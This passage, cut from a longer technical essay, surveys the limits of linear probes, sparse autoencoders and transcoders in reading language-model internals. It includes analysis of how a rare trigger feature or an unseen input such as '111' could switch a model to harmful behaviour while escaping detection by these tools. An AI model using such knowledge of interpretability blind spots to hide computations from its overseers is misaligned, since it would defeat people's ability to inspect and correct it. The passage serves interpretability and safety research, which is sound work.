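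A probe can be accurate while explaining little variance, because it could give the right sign on every input with scores very close to zero. A theorem by Jürgen Forster implies that perfect classification of all N-bit parities takes at least about 2^(N/2) dimensions, which is only 1,024 for 20 features. But the margins would be tiny. If the activations are scaled so that their average squared length is 1, and every probe has length 1, the average margin for χ_S is at most the length of the vector E[χ_S h]. The squares of these lengths, over all 2ᴺ parities, add up to at most 1, so the lengths average at most 2^(−N/2). For 20 features that is about 0.001, whatever the number of dimensions, and ordinary variation in the text would overwhelm it.

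### Exponentially many features, a few at a time

All this seems to conflict with the theorem by Garg and colleagues that a layer can store exponentially many features and make every one of them linearly readable. Their construction is simple. Give each feature a random direction whose entries are all +1/√d or −1/√d. With enough dimensions, every pair of directions has an inner product smaller than some μ. If at most k features are active, with strengths of at most 1, the interference in any reading is below kμ. To keep it under ε, set μ = ε/k, and their probability bound shows that suitable directions exist once

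d > 4k² ln(m)/ε²

For a million features, four active at a time and an error below 0.5, this comes to 3,537 dimensions. For a billion features with three active, it is 2,984. The required dimension depends strongly on how many features are active at once and only weakly on the total number of features.

For parities of 20 balanced features, by contrast, k is 524,288 on essentially every input, because exactly half of the 1,048,576 parities are odd unless all 20 features are off. The theorem then offers no saving over giving each parity its own dimension. The two results are consistent because one applies to features that are nearly always off and the other to properties that are on half the time.

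Most properties of text are rarely active, so one layer can make pairwise XORs readable for many more features than the limit of 90 suggests. Suppose a model has 1,000 features, ten of them active on each input, and also stores the AND of every pair. That is 500,500 directions, but only 10 + 45 = 55 are active at once. If the directions are random and the layer has 4,096 dimensions, each reading has noise of about √55/64 = 0.12. The XOR of two features is the sum of their readings minus twice the reading of their AND, which raises the noise to 0.28. A probe with a threshold at 0.5 is then right about 96% of the time.

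The same scheme breaks down at three. The parity of three bits is

b₁ + b₂ + b₃ − 2(b₁b₂ + b₁b₃ + b₂b₃) + 4b₁b₂b₃

so the model must also store the AND of every triple, which brings the number of active directions to 175. The weights are larger and there are seven readings instead of three, so the noise is now 1.15 and accuracy falls to about 67%. If all eight combinations are equally common, a linear classifier that uses only the three separate bits gets 75%. This is an idealised calculation, but it shows how steeply the by-product can decay between pairs and triples, as Shah expected.

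A model also has to compute the ANDs before it can store them, and computing them takes more resources than storing them. *Compressed Computation* cites constructions in which the number of neurons grows roughly with the square root of the number of ANDs, whereas the number of dimensions needed to store them can grow with only the logarithm. This favors computing only some of the possible combinations.

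We should therefore expect probes to find many XORs of pairs, including some that the model never uses, but most parities of larger groups have no readable direction in any one layer. A particular parity of ten features can still have one, because it takes up at most one of the layer's dimensions, and training can produce that direction if the parity helps to predict text.

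## Nonlinear and multidimensional features found in language models

Linear probes and sparse dictionaries recover a great deal of information from language models, but researchers have also found properties that no single direction captures. Linear probes can still read some of these easily. A day of the week, for example, occupies two coordinates instead of one, which barely hinders a linear probe. But some small recurrent networks store sequences in a form that linear probes fail to read.

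### Circles for days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for properties that need more than one dimension. Any two unrelated features span a plane, so their definition had to exclude such pairs. They call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift of its coordinates, it splits into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude could be independent parts, and dog breeds with one direction each would be parts that are never active together. An irreducible feature cannot be split in either way.

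The days of the week, spaced evenly around a circle, are irreducible. With Monday at angle zero, knowing the horizontal coordinate narrows the vertical one to at most two values, so the two are not independent. Both are nonzero for six of the seven days, so they are not mutually exclusive either. Rotation doesn't change this, because the days still lie evenly spaced on a circle.

Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues replaced the strict definition with two scores for a cloud of points in a plane. The first is the lowest mutual information (a measure of statistical dependence) between the two coordinates over all rotations of the plane. The second is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around some line. Good candidates have a high first score and a low second score.

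SAEs tend to split a circle into many patches, as one did in the small modular addition network, and latents for neighbouring patches have similar directions. Engels and colleagues therefore looked for candidate multidimensional features by grouping latents with similar directions, rebuilding the activations from one group at a time, and scoring the results. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the one for days of the week ranked 9th, the one for months 28th, and the one for years of the twentieth century 15th. Each formed a circle in calendar order. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

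To test whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. The researchers then fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's token to a point on a circle, moved that point to a different day, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer nearly as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions, so a model can have the circle without being able to calculate with it.

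Engels and colleagues accept that these features are still linear in the sense that each lies in a small linear subspace. A linear probe can recover most of the information in a circle. A probe that points at Wednesday gives 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and less for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Wednesday from the rest. A probe that points midway between Saturday and Sunday gives 0.90 for both and at most 0.22 for any weekday. But a straight cut can only separate one arc of the circle from the rest, so no linear probe on the circle's two coordinates can detect "Monday, Wednesday or Friday". A probe on the full activation probably could, since the activation also distinguishes the words.

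Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable examples. They don't know whether such features are rare, whether most need more than two dimensions, or whether the clustering missed them.

### Addition on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found circles at work in ordinary arithmetic. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which the models got right 80.5%, 77.2% and 98% of the time. In each model, the activation for a number a is close to a weighted sum of nine terms. One is a itself, and the others are

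cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first term moves along a line as the number *a* increases, while each cosine and sine pair goes around a circle once every *T* numbers. Together they trace a kind of helix. The position on the circle with period 10, for example, gives the last digit of *a*.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by running GPT-J on one sum and inserting the activation for a number from another sum. The full activation raised the score of the other sum's answer by 8.3. The nine-term helix fit raised it by 7.2, and the nine directions along which the activations vary most raised it by 6.1. The helix did worse than those nine directions on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so the model stores more about numbers than the helix captures.

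In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for a and b to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, which later MLPs convert into token scores. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not determine how the MLPs combine the helices. They suspect the MLPs use the trigonometric identities of the "clock" algorithm, whose role is disputed even in small networks trained on modular addition.

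The circle with period 2 involves a small parity computation. Its cosine is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, and for a sum

cos(π(a + b)) = cos(πa) × cos(πb)

This is XOR in plus/minus form, because a sum is odd when exactly one of its two terms is odd. As in the hand-built parity circuit, a linear probe can't get the answer from the two separate inputs, but once the model has built the helix for a + b, the probe can read the answer from one coordinate. The model needs no such computation to tell whether a single number is odd, since each of these numbers is one token and the model can learn which tokens are odd.

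### Counting characters along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) traced a longer computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. In text with a fixed line width, a model has to predict a line break whenever the next word will not fit. Because its input consists of tokens rather than characters, it has to add up the token lengths since the last line break, compare the total with the width of earlier lines, and allow for the length of the next word.

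The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variation requires six dimensions. The count therefore does not lie along one direction, even though a linear probe after layer 1 explains 98.5% of its variance. Ten latents in a sparse dictionary cover overlapping stretches of the curve, with two or three active at a time.

A curve can keep 150 counts distinguishable while all the activations stay at a similar length, and it needs far fewer than 150 dimensions. To do the same along a single direction, the model would have to make some activations far larger than others. The model can also rotate a curve, which it can't do with a line.

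Some attention heads detect the end of a line by using a rotation to align the curve for the current character count with a similar curve for the line width. The alignment is slightly offset, so the match is strongest when only a few characters remain. One of these heads responds similarly with 5 and with 17 characters left, but several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate.

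In its late layers, the model represents the space remaining on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a linear function of the two can determine whether the word fits. A plane in a three-dimensional projection predicts line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen line break scores higher than a randomly chosen non-break, so guessing gives 0.5.

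Interventions confirmed that the model uses the curve. Removing the six-dimensional subspace at an early layer worsened predictions mainly where a line break came next, and changing the stored count changed where the model broke the line.

Linear readouts can therefore recover the main quantities in this computation, at least approximately. But Gurnee and colleagues made little progress when they started with probes, because they were probing for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of position and line width, and not because of the representation's shape. They identified the right quantities only after looking at dictionary features.

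### Sequences stored in layers

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) gives a clearer example of nonlinear representation. The team trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older kind of network that reads tokens one at a time and keeps its memory in a single list of numbers, the hidden state. Each network read up to nine random symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then had to repeat them.

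Large networks gave each position in the sequence its own subspace. The smallest, with 48 or 64 numbers in the hidden state, used the same directions for every position and distinguished positions by scale, with the first symbol largest, the second smaller, and so on. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to read and remove the outermost symbol before it can read the next.

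A one-dimensional example shows why a linear probe fails. Each symbol x is either A (+1) or B (−1), and the number h = x₁ + 0.4x₂ stores two symbols.

| Sequence | BB | BA | AB | AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | −1.4 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| First symbol | B | B | A | A |
| Second symbol | B | A | B | A |

A threshold at zero recovers the first symbol. The second symbol's value alternates along the line, as odd and even counts do in the parity circuit, so no single threshold can recover it. Subtracting the first symbol's value and then checking the sign of the remainder recovers it in two easy steps.

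The researchers tested three possible representations by editing the hidden state to change particular symbols. An edit succeeded if the network then repeated the altered sequence.

| Size of hidden state | One subspace per position | One subspace per pair of neighbouring symbols | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
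| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The onion edit also works in large networks that have linear representations, so its success alone does not show how a network stores a sequence. The failure of both linear edits in the small networks is stronger evidence. Linear probes also failed there, as did MLP probes that had to output the whole sequence at once. Only probes that removed one symbol at a time could recover the sequence. Making a probe nonlinear is therefore not always enough, because it may also need to compute its output in the right steps.

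Nobody has shown that large language models use onion-like storage. It suits information that a network reads back in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, but they suggest that language models could be under similar pressure to use it, because these models pack many features into relatively few dimensions. A later comparison, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), found that linear probes read stored sequences almost perfectly from plain recurrent networks but were less accurate at some positions in two gated designs, GRUs and LSTMs. Onion-like storage would produce this pattern, but other causes could too.

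### What the logit lens misses

A function vector is a direction that makes a language model carry out a particular task. To get one for naming capital cities, researchers average the model's activations on prompts that include worked examples and subtract the average on prompts that don't. Adding this vector to the activation on a new prompt often makes the model name the capital.

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested whether the answers to such tasks can be read from a model's activations. The study covered 12 tasks and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which makes 72 combinations. Nadaf used three methods:

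- The logit lens applies the model's own unembedding to an intermediate activation, as if that layer were the last.
- The tuned lens, in the simple form that Nadaf used, first rescales and shifts each entry of the activation to correct for differences between layers.
- The MLP probe is a small trained network with 1,024 hidden units.

A method passed if, at its best layer, the right token was among its ten highest-scoring tokens in at least 10% of examples.

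| Result | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Logit lens passed | 61 |
| Only the tuned lens passed, of the two lenses | 1 |
| Only the MLP probe passed | 5 |
| Nothing passed | 5 |

The MLP probe also had to pass a control, because a network of that size can score well by memorising common answers. Nadaf tested it on words missing from its training data and trained an identical probe on shuffled labels, which gave each word a random answer from the same task. The real probe passed only if it beat the shuffled one by at least five percentage points. When the task was to name an object's colour, the real probes scored 82–88% and the shuffled ones 88–99%. The task has only about eight colours, so ten guesses can include them all.

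The MLP probe's most striking advantage was in finding the first letter of a word in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, where it scored 91%, compared with 8% for the logit lens and 35% for the shuffled probe. Nadaf concludes that the model encodes this information nonlinearly, but the study did not include an ordinary linear probe. The logit lens reads only along the directions that the model uses for output, and this tuned lens cannot rotate them. The first letter could be encoded along another direction that a trained linear probe would read easily.

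The five combinations in which nothing passed are not good evidence of hidden information either. Three involve object colours, for which the control makes a pass almost impossible. In Gemma's base version, the MLP probe failed the control even though the logit lens found the colour 73% of the time. The fourth involves synonyms, where answers vary so much that training a probe on about 70 words covers few of the answers it needs. The fifth involves plurals, which have the same problem. In Gemma's base version, the MLP probe scored 0% on plurals, while the logit lens scored 80%.

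Nadaf's main finding is that function vectors can produce correct answers that the logit lens cannot read at any layer. Part of this may come from the scoring, because Nadaf counted an answer as correct if it appeared anywhere in the next five tokens but applied the lens only to the first. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a function vector produced the right capital up to 88% of the time, but the logit lens showed it in at most 8% of cases, even after Nadaf added the vector. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own prediction of the next token, so the right answer probably came later or as a different token from the one Nadaf was looking for.

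In other cases, the model may not have computed the answer until Nadaf added the vector. For object colours in the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the logit lens result rose from about 1% to 92% with the vector. This was one of the five combinations in which nothing had passed, because Nadaf had run all three methods on prompts without the vector.

### Linear and nonlinear probes compared

Comparing linear and nonlinear probes is fairer when both are trained on the same activations. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) did this for the locations of places and the dates of people, works and events in three sizes of Llama 2. The nonlinear probe was better in only nine of 18 comparisons, and never by more than 0.02 in R². For places around the world, R² in the largest model was 0.911 with a linear probe and 0.926 with a nonlinear one.

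More recent studies mostly agree. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) probed four audio-language models for information in a speaker's voice other than the words. Across 19 layers, nonlinear probes were on average one percentage point less accurate than linear ones, and at best 0.4 points more accurate. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), nonlinear probes were more accurate overall but led to the same conclusions about which models and layers represented direction best. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) used probes to find directions that strengthen or weaken a persona in Llama 3 8B. Linear and nonlinear probes worked about equally well, except that the nonlinear probe was roughly 50% more effective at strengthening a "Chinese" persona.

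*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) found a larger gap in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. At layer 2, a linear probe scored 0.045 on spatial relations and a nonlinear probe scored 0.214. But at every layer, both kinds of probe scored below the 0.359 that a linear probe achieved from just a list of the words in the text. The relation therefore seems to have been lost from the activation rather than hidden in a nonlinear form.

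A nonlinear probe can also score higher by computing the answer from parts in the activation, rather than finding the answer already there. The gain also depends on the baseline. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) treats a large gap between an MLP and the logit lens as a sign of nonlinear encoding, but an ordinary linear probe might close that gap, as in Nadaf's study.

Most of these studies test single properties that are useful for a model to compute in full, such as a city's location. They provide less evidence about joint properties, which a linear probe is more likely to miss.

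### How much of this resembles parity

Bhandari and colleagues (2026) came close to testing parity directly in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*. They wanted to detect from a model's activations whether its answer to a trivia question was wrong. After each answer, they added the word "True" or "False" and trained probes to detect whether that word was accurate. The label is positive for a correct answer marked "True" or a wrong answer marked "False", which is XOR with the output reversed. All four combinations of correctness and added word were equally common in training, so neither predicted the label on its own.

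| Model | Best linear probe (AUROC) | MLP probe (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.63 | 0.73 |

If the models had stored correctness and the added word only along separate directions, a linear probe would score 0.5. The linear probes' higher scores suggest that the models had already partly combined the two. The reason the MLP probes scored even higher is less clear. Bhandari and colleagues point out that these probes may have computed the XOR themselves.

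The linear probes may also have had too little data to fit well, which Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) suggested as a reason for such gaps. Bhandari and colleagues checked this by training on the full dataset of about 1.2 million examples instead of 20,000, which closed 41% of the gap for Llama and 25% for Qwen. The MLP probes also did best in five of six tests on new sets of questions. In the sixth, the simplest linear probe, which uses only the difference between the two classes' average activations, scored 0.67 and the MLP scored 0.57.

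The other parity-like cases, such as whether a sum is odd, also combine two quantities at a time. Lee and Kondor note that recovering a sentence's grammatical structure from activations already requires a quadratic readout, which multiplies pairs of coordinates.

None of these studies found a large language model using a natural function of many properties whose value cannot be predicted even slightly from any smaller group of them. This is only weak evidence that models have no such functions, because the methods would be unlikely to find one. To train a probe, a researcher has to label the right combination of properties, and 1,000 properties form 499,500 pairs but more than 8 trillion groups of five. The clustering method of Engels and colleagues finds shapes formed by several similar latents, but a parity that the model has already computed needs only one direction. A dictionary would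 represent that parity with at most one latent, which would fire on texts with no obvious common theme.

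## What sparse dictionaries leave out or get wrong

A sparse autoencoder may have no latent for a joint property even after the model has computed that property and stored it along one direction. A dictionary can reconstruct activations well while omitting rare features or pointing its latents in the wrong directions. A sparse replacement for a whole layer can also produce the right outputs by a different method from the one the layer uses.

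### The part that an SAE fails to rebuild

The reconstruction error is the difference between an activation h and the SAE's reconstruction, ĥ. Researchers usually report its size as the share of the variation in h that ĥ leaves unexplained. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. With about 160 latents active per token, the SAE left 15% of the variation unexplained.

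Researchers measure how much this error matters by replacing the activation h with the SAE's reconstruction ĥ and running the rest of the model. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* (2024) reports that this reduced GPT-4's performance to about that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) cites that figure and tries to reduce this kind of loss by adapting the language model to the SAE.

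The same damage can look trivial on another common measure, "loss recovered", which compares using the SAE with deleting the activation. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 2.3 with the SAE and 12 with the activation deleted. The SAE then recovers 97% of the loss. But language models improve slowly with scale, so a rise of 0.3 can undo the gains from a large part of their training.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted the best linear map from h to the error for SAEs trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variation, depending on the SAE.

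Missing features would produce a linearly predictable error. If an SAE has no latent for tennis, the error includes the tennis direction whenever the text is about tennis, and a linear map can often predict that part of the error from the activation h. The predictable part shrank as the SAEs got wider, but in the middle layers the unpredictable part stayed about the same size with the number of active latents fixed.

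The unpredictable part, which Engels and his co-authors call nonlinear error, also looks less like a sum of features than the predictable part does. New SAEs trained on each part separately left 59% of the nonlinear error unexplained, compared with 54% of the linear error, and the latents for the nonlinear error were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are small. But the nonlinear error worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so it isn't harmless noise.

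The nonlinear part of an SAE's error, which no linear function of the activation h can predict, might contain properties that no single direction captures. A wider SAE would never learn these. The nonlinear part might also come from the SAE itself, because the encoder's threshold makes its errors nonlinear in h. To test whether the encoder was responsible, Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with a step-by-step search for the best latents for each activation. This reduced the total unexplained variation by 3–5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. A weak encoder is therefore not the main cause, but the dictionary's directions could still be.

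A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that an SAE has captured a computation. In the hand-built parity circuit, an SAE can reconstruct the activations just before the MLP layer with zero error even though its dictionary has no latent for the parity.

### Right outputs from the wrong mechanism

A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from that layer's input, so researchers can use it to replace an MLP layer when they trace a computation. Olah (2025) shows in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that a transcoder can match a layer's outputs while computing them differently. Olah describes the results as very preliminary.

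The layer in this example computes the absolute value of each input, which takes two ReLU units:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random inputs found these two units. Olah then changed the training data so that 5% of it consisted of copies of a single point, p, with ones in the first three positions and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder developed a latent that fired on p and output p, and its ordinary latents for the three inputs shifted so that they no longer fired on that point. The real layer treats p like any other input. The transcoder memorised p because one active latent is sparser than three, and it did so more readily when p was repeated more often or the sparsity penalty was stronger.

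Parity gives a transcoder the same incentive even without repeated data. Suppose an MLP computes the parity of three bits by adding them up, as in the hand-built circuit, and that 111 never occurs in the transcoder's training data. Three latents are then enough to match the layer on every training example:

ReLU(b₁ − b₂ − b₃) + ReLU(b₂ − b₁ − b₃) + ReLU(b₃ − b₁ − b₂)

| Bits on | Layer's output | Transcoder's output | Active units in the layer | Active latents |
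|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 (never in training) | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The transcoder makes no errors in training and is sparser than a faithful copy of the layer, so its loss is lower. Someone studying it would conclude that the layer responds only when exactly one bit is on. If 111 set off some harmful behaviour, they would miss it. Adding examples of 111 would produce a fourth latent and correct the output, but the transcoder would still be a list of cases. With ten bits, that list has 512 entries, and the transcoder needs examples of each.

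Olah proposes fixing this by making the transcoder match the layer's Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. This would expose the false parity mechanism if the bits vary in strength. Suppose the first bit is at 0.9 and the others are at 0. Raising the second bit a little raises the layer's output, because the sum gets closer to 1, but it lowers the transcoder's output, because b₁ − b₂ − b₃ shrinks.

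In the absolute-value example, matching the Jacobian removed the memorised latent but left some of the others slightly wrong. Olah doubts that an exact match is desirable in a real model, where superposition blurs the Jacobian. A transcoder could also match the Jacobian spuriously by adding latents that have large weights but barely fire.

An ordinary transcoder has to match the true activation after every layer, which limits how far its mechanism can drift from the model's. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* studies transcoders whose latents can write to several later layers. In a toy model with known features, the training loss pushed these transcoders to skip intermediate steps, and there was also evidence of this problem in real language models. For example, a model might compute the XOR of two bits in one layer and combine it with a third bit in the next.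 A cross-layer transcoder could produce the parity of all three bits from pattern detectors in the first layer, which would hide the model's intermediate XOR step.

### Rare features come last

Peng and colleagues prove that larger dictionaries recover features roughly in order of how common they are. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all features except the m most common. Under their assumptions, a dictionary with m latents recovers every feature for which

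pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m. The reason is that a dictionary with room for the m most common features could keep its error down to roughly T(m). Omitting a feature much more common than that would cost more than all the rare ones together. The theorem assumes that activations really are sparse sums of features, that any two features sometimes occur apart, that the SAE uses the right number of latents per input, and that training gets reasonably close to the lowest possible loss.

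A trigger is an input that switches a model to different behaviour. If a trigger's feature is active on one token in a billion, the theorem guarantees a latent for that feature only when all the features left out of the dictionary are *together* active on fewer than one token in a billion.

The number of latents needed to include the trigger depends on how quickly features become rare. If the feature of rank r is active on one token in r², the trigger is about the 32,000th most common feature, and a dictionary of that size would include it if SAEs recovered features exactly in order of frequency. But T(m) is about 1/m, so even with C = 1 the theorem's guarantee requires a billion latents. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees, so the true requirement could be much lower. It could also be higher if frequency falls more slowly. If the feature of rank r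 is active on one token in r^1.5, the trigger's rank is a million.

An SAE can also miss a feature because its training data contain too few examples of it. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs on 500 million tokens, and a sample that size has a 61% chance of not containing our trigger. Ten billion tokens would contain it about ten times, but a latent for it would still reduce the average error only 1/100,000 as much as a latent for an equally strong feature found in one token in 10,000.

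Korznikov and colleagues also tested recovery on artificial activations, where they knew the true features. They stored 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with frequencies ranging from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000, and gave each SAE the right number of latents and the right sparsity. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variation. The best, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input, recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

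Training an SAE on text in which a feature is common takes much less compute than training it on more general text, because the theorem concerns how often the feature appears in the SAE's own training data. This may be why SAEs trained on chat transcripts had good latents for refusal while those trained on pretraining text did not. But collecting such text requires knowing roughly what the trigger looks like.

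### Familiar features in new combinations

An SAE can also fail when every feature is common. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial activations in which certain features never occurred together, then tested them on those combinations. In the simplest version, feature 1 appeared with feature 2, and feature 2 with feature 3, but feature 1 never appeared with feature 3. All the features were stored linearly.

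The researchers replaced the SAE's encoder with an iterative solver to find out which part of the SAE was failing. For each activation, the solver searches for a sparse combination of directions that rebuilds it. When they gave the solver the true directions, a classifier using its output was about 97% accurate on new combinations, for anything from 50 to 10,000 features. When they gave it the SAE's directions, the solver did little better than the SAE's own encoder. The activations therefore contained the information, and the SAE's dictionary of directions was the main obstacle.

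More data did not help the SAEs, but it did help an older method that learns its dictionary with the iterative solver. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, that method's correlation between recovered and true feature strengths rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 by 1,000 examples. But with 10,000 features, the correlation fell to about 0.3. Nobody has yet shown a method that learns accurate dictionaries at the scale of a language model.

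A one-pass encoder can fail even when the dictionary is perfect. For example, three features might be stored in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart and strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The inner products of the activation with the three directions are then 0.3, 0 and −0.3. After the ReLU, the encoder outputs 0.3 for the first feature and 0 for the other two, so it understates the first and misses the second. An iterative solver would recover 0.4 and 0.2.

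This example adapts one from *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which proves that, for arrangements like this one, such an encoder minimises the reconstruction loss of a simplified SAE with no offsets or sparsity penalty. The encoder fully recovers the features only when they are so rare that hardly any two are active together. The paper uses strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, which give exactly the same activation as the strengths here because the three directions cancel when their strengths are equal. No decoder could tell the two cases apart without assuming that few features are active.

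There is less evidence from real language models. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, the older dictionary method averaged 95.8% accuracy, an SAE 94.6% and a linear probe on the raw activations 95.6%. None of these tasks tested combinations of concepts that were absent from training, so the failure on new combinations has so far appeared only in artificial data.

Other artificial tests also point to poor dictionaries. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, D. (2026) trained 200 SAEs on features that tended to occur together, and none recovered the whole dictionary. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the typical latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.5–0.7 with the closest true feature. (Cosine similarity is the inner product of two directions scaled to length 1.) The SAEs also used about ten times as many active latents as there were active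 features, so they did not meet the recovery theorem's requirement of the right sparsity.

### Comparisons with random dictionaries

If an SAE's directions can be so wrong while its reconstruction looks good, other standard tests may be just as easy to pass. Korznikov and colleagues checked this on real activations by training SAEs with some parts fixed at random values. One version froze the decoder directions, one froze the encoder, and one let each decoder direction move only as far as a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point. The paper's main comparison is:

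| Test | Fully trained SAE | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting when a latent fires from a description of it | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a known concept with a single latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The reconstruction figure comes from the version in which training could move the directions a little from their random starting points, so the directions are less random than they might seem. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 along any perpendicular direction that training favours. With the decoder fully frozen, the SAE explained only 58% of the variation and scored 0.57–0.62 on changing facts.

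Yet in one comparison, even the fully frozen decoder detected concepts as well as the trained SAE, with both scoring 0.70. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a given concept by chance. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general.

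Peng and colleagues found a consistency across SAEs that these random baselines could not easily reproduce. They trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in every larger SAE. Two partly frozen SAEs with different random starting points would fail this test, because even if a latent in each moved as far as allowed towards the same feature, the two latents' cosine similarity would be only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

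SAEs trained on different datasets shared 26–59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for the directions along which the activations vary most. Some broad features that disappeared in medium-sized SAEs, such as "begins with the letter a", reappeared in the largest ones. These results are evidence that SAE features are not arbitrary. But common features were the most likely to persist, and Peng and colleagues have not yet tested residual streams.

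Ghosh and colleagues did test language models, and found much less agreement when the SAEs had little training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on smaller amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. A latent counted as shared if both its encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same reference latent. For Gemma 2 2B, the shares were:

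| Training tokens | SAE with a limit on active latents | SAE with a firing penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the latents have settled. In one weakly matched pair, the latent from the smaller run fired on the word "average" and nearby statistical terms, while its counterpart in the reference fired on mathematical formatting. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latents have the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs started from the same random weights. Runs with different starting weights might agree less.

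### What more data or a better encoder would fix

A better encoder can recover features that a one-pass encoder loses, but only if the dictionary is good. With the dictionaries that current SAEs learn, a better encoder made little difference to the nonlinear error or to new combinations.

Training on more data makes latents more reproducible and, if the dictionary is also wider, captures rarer features. No feature is too rare to recover in principle, but recovering one whose trigger appears once in a billion tokens would take an impractical amount of data and compute, unless someone can guess which texts to add.

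The failure on new combinations is not a limit in principle either, because the solver succeeded when it had the true directions. Learning those directions is computationally hard in the worst case, as Korznikov and colleagues point out, but the problem may be easier for language models. The nonlinear error is harder to classify because nobody knows how much of it comes from the model and how much from the SAE.

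Two of the limits would remain even with unlimited computing power. Even a perfect dictionary has no latent for a parity that the model has not computed yet. A transcoder trained only on a layer's outputs for a sample of inputs can always match those outputs with a different mechanism, one that goes wrong on inputs outside the sample. The layer's weights determine its output when all three bits are 1, and anyone can check that output by setting the bits and running the layer, but they first have to suspect that this combination matters.

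## Where a hidden computation has to show itself

When a standard transformer computes a parity and uses it to choose between two tokens, it must at some point hold the answer in a form that a linear readout can recover. If it could act on the parity without doing so, that would be more worrying than a parity it has not computed yet.

### The last layer

Just before the unembedding, most transformers normalise the activation, which means rescaling it to a standard size. Let n be the normalised activation, and let u_A and u_B be the unembedding vectors of tokens A and B. The softmax then gives

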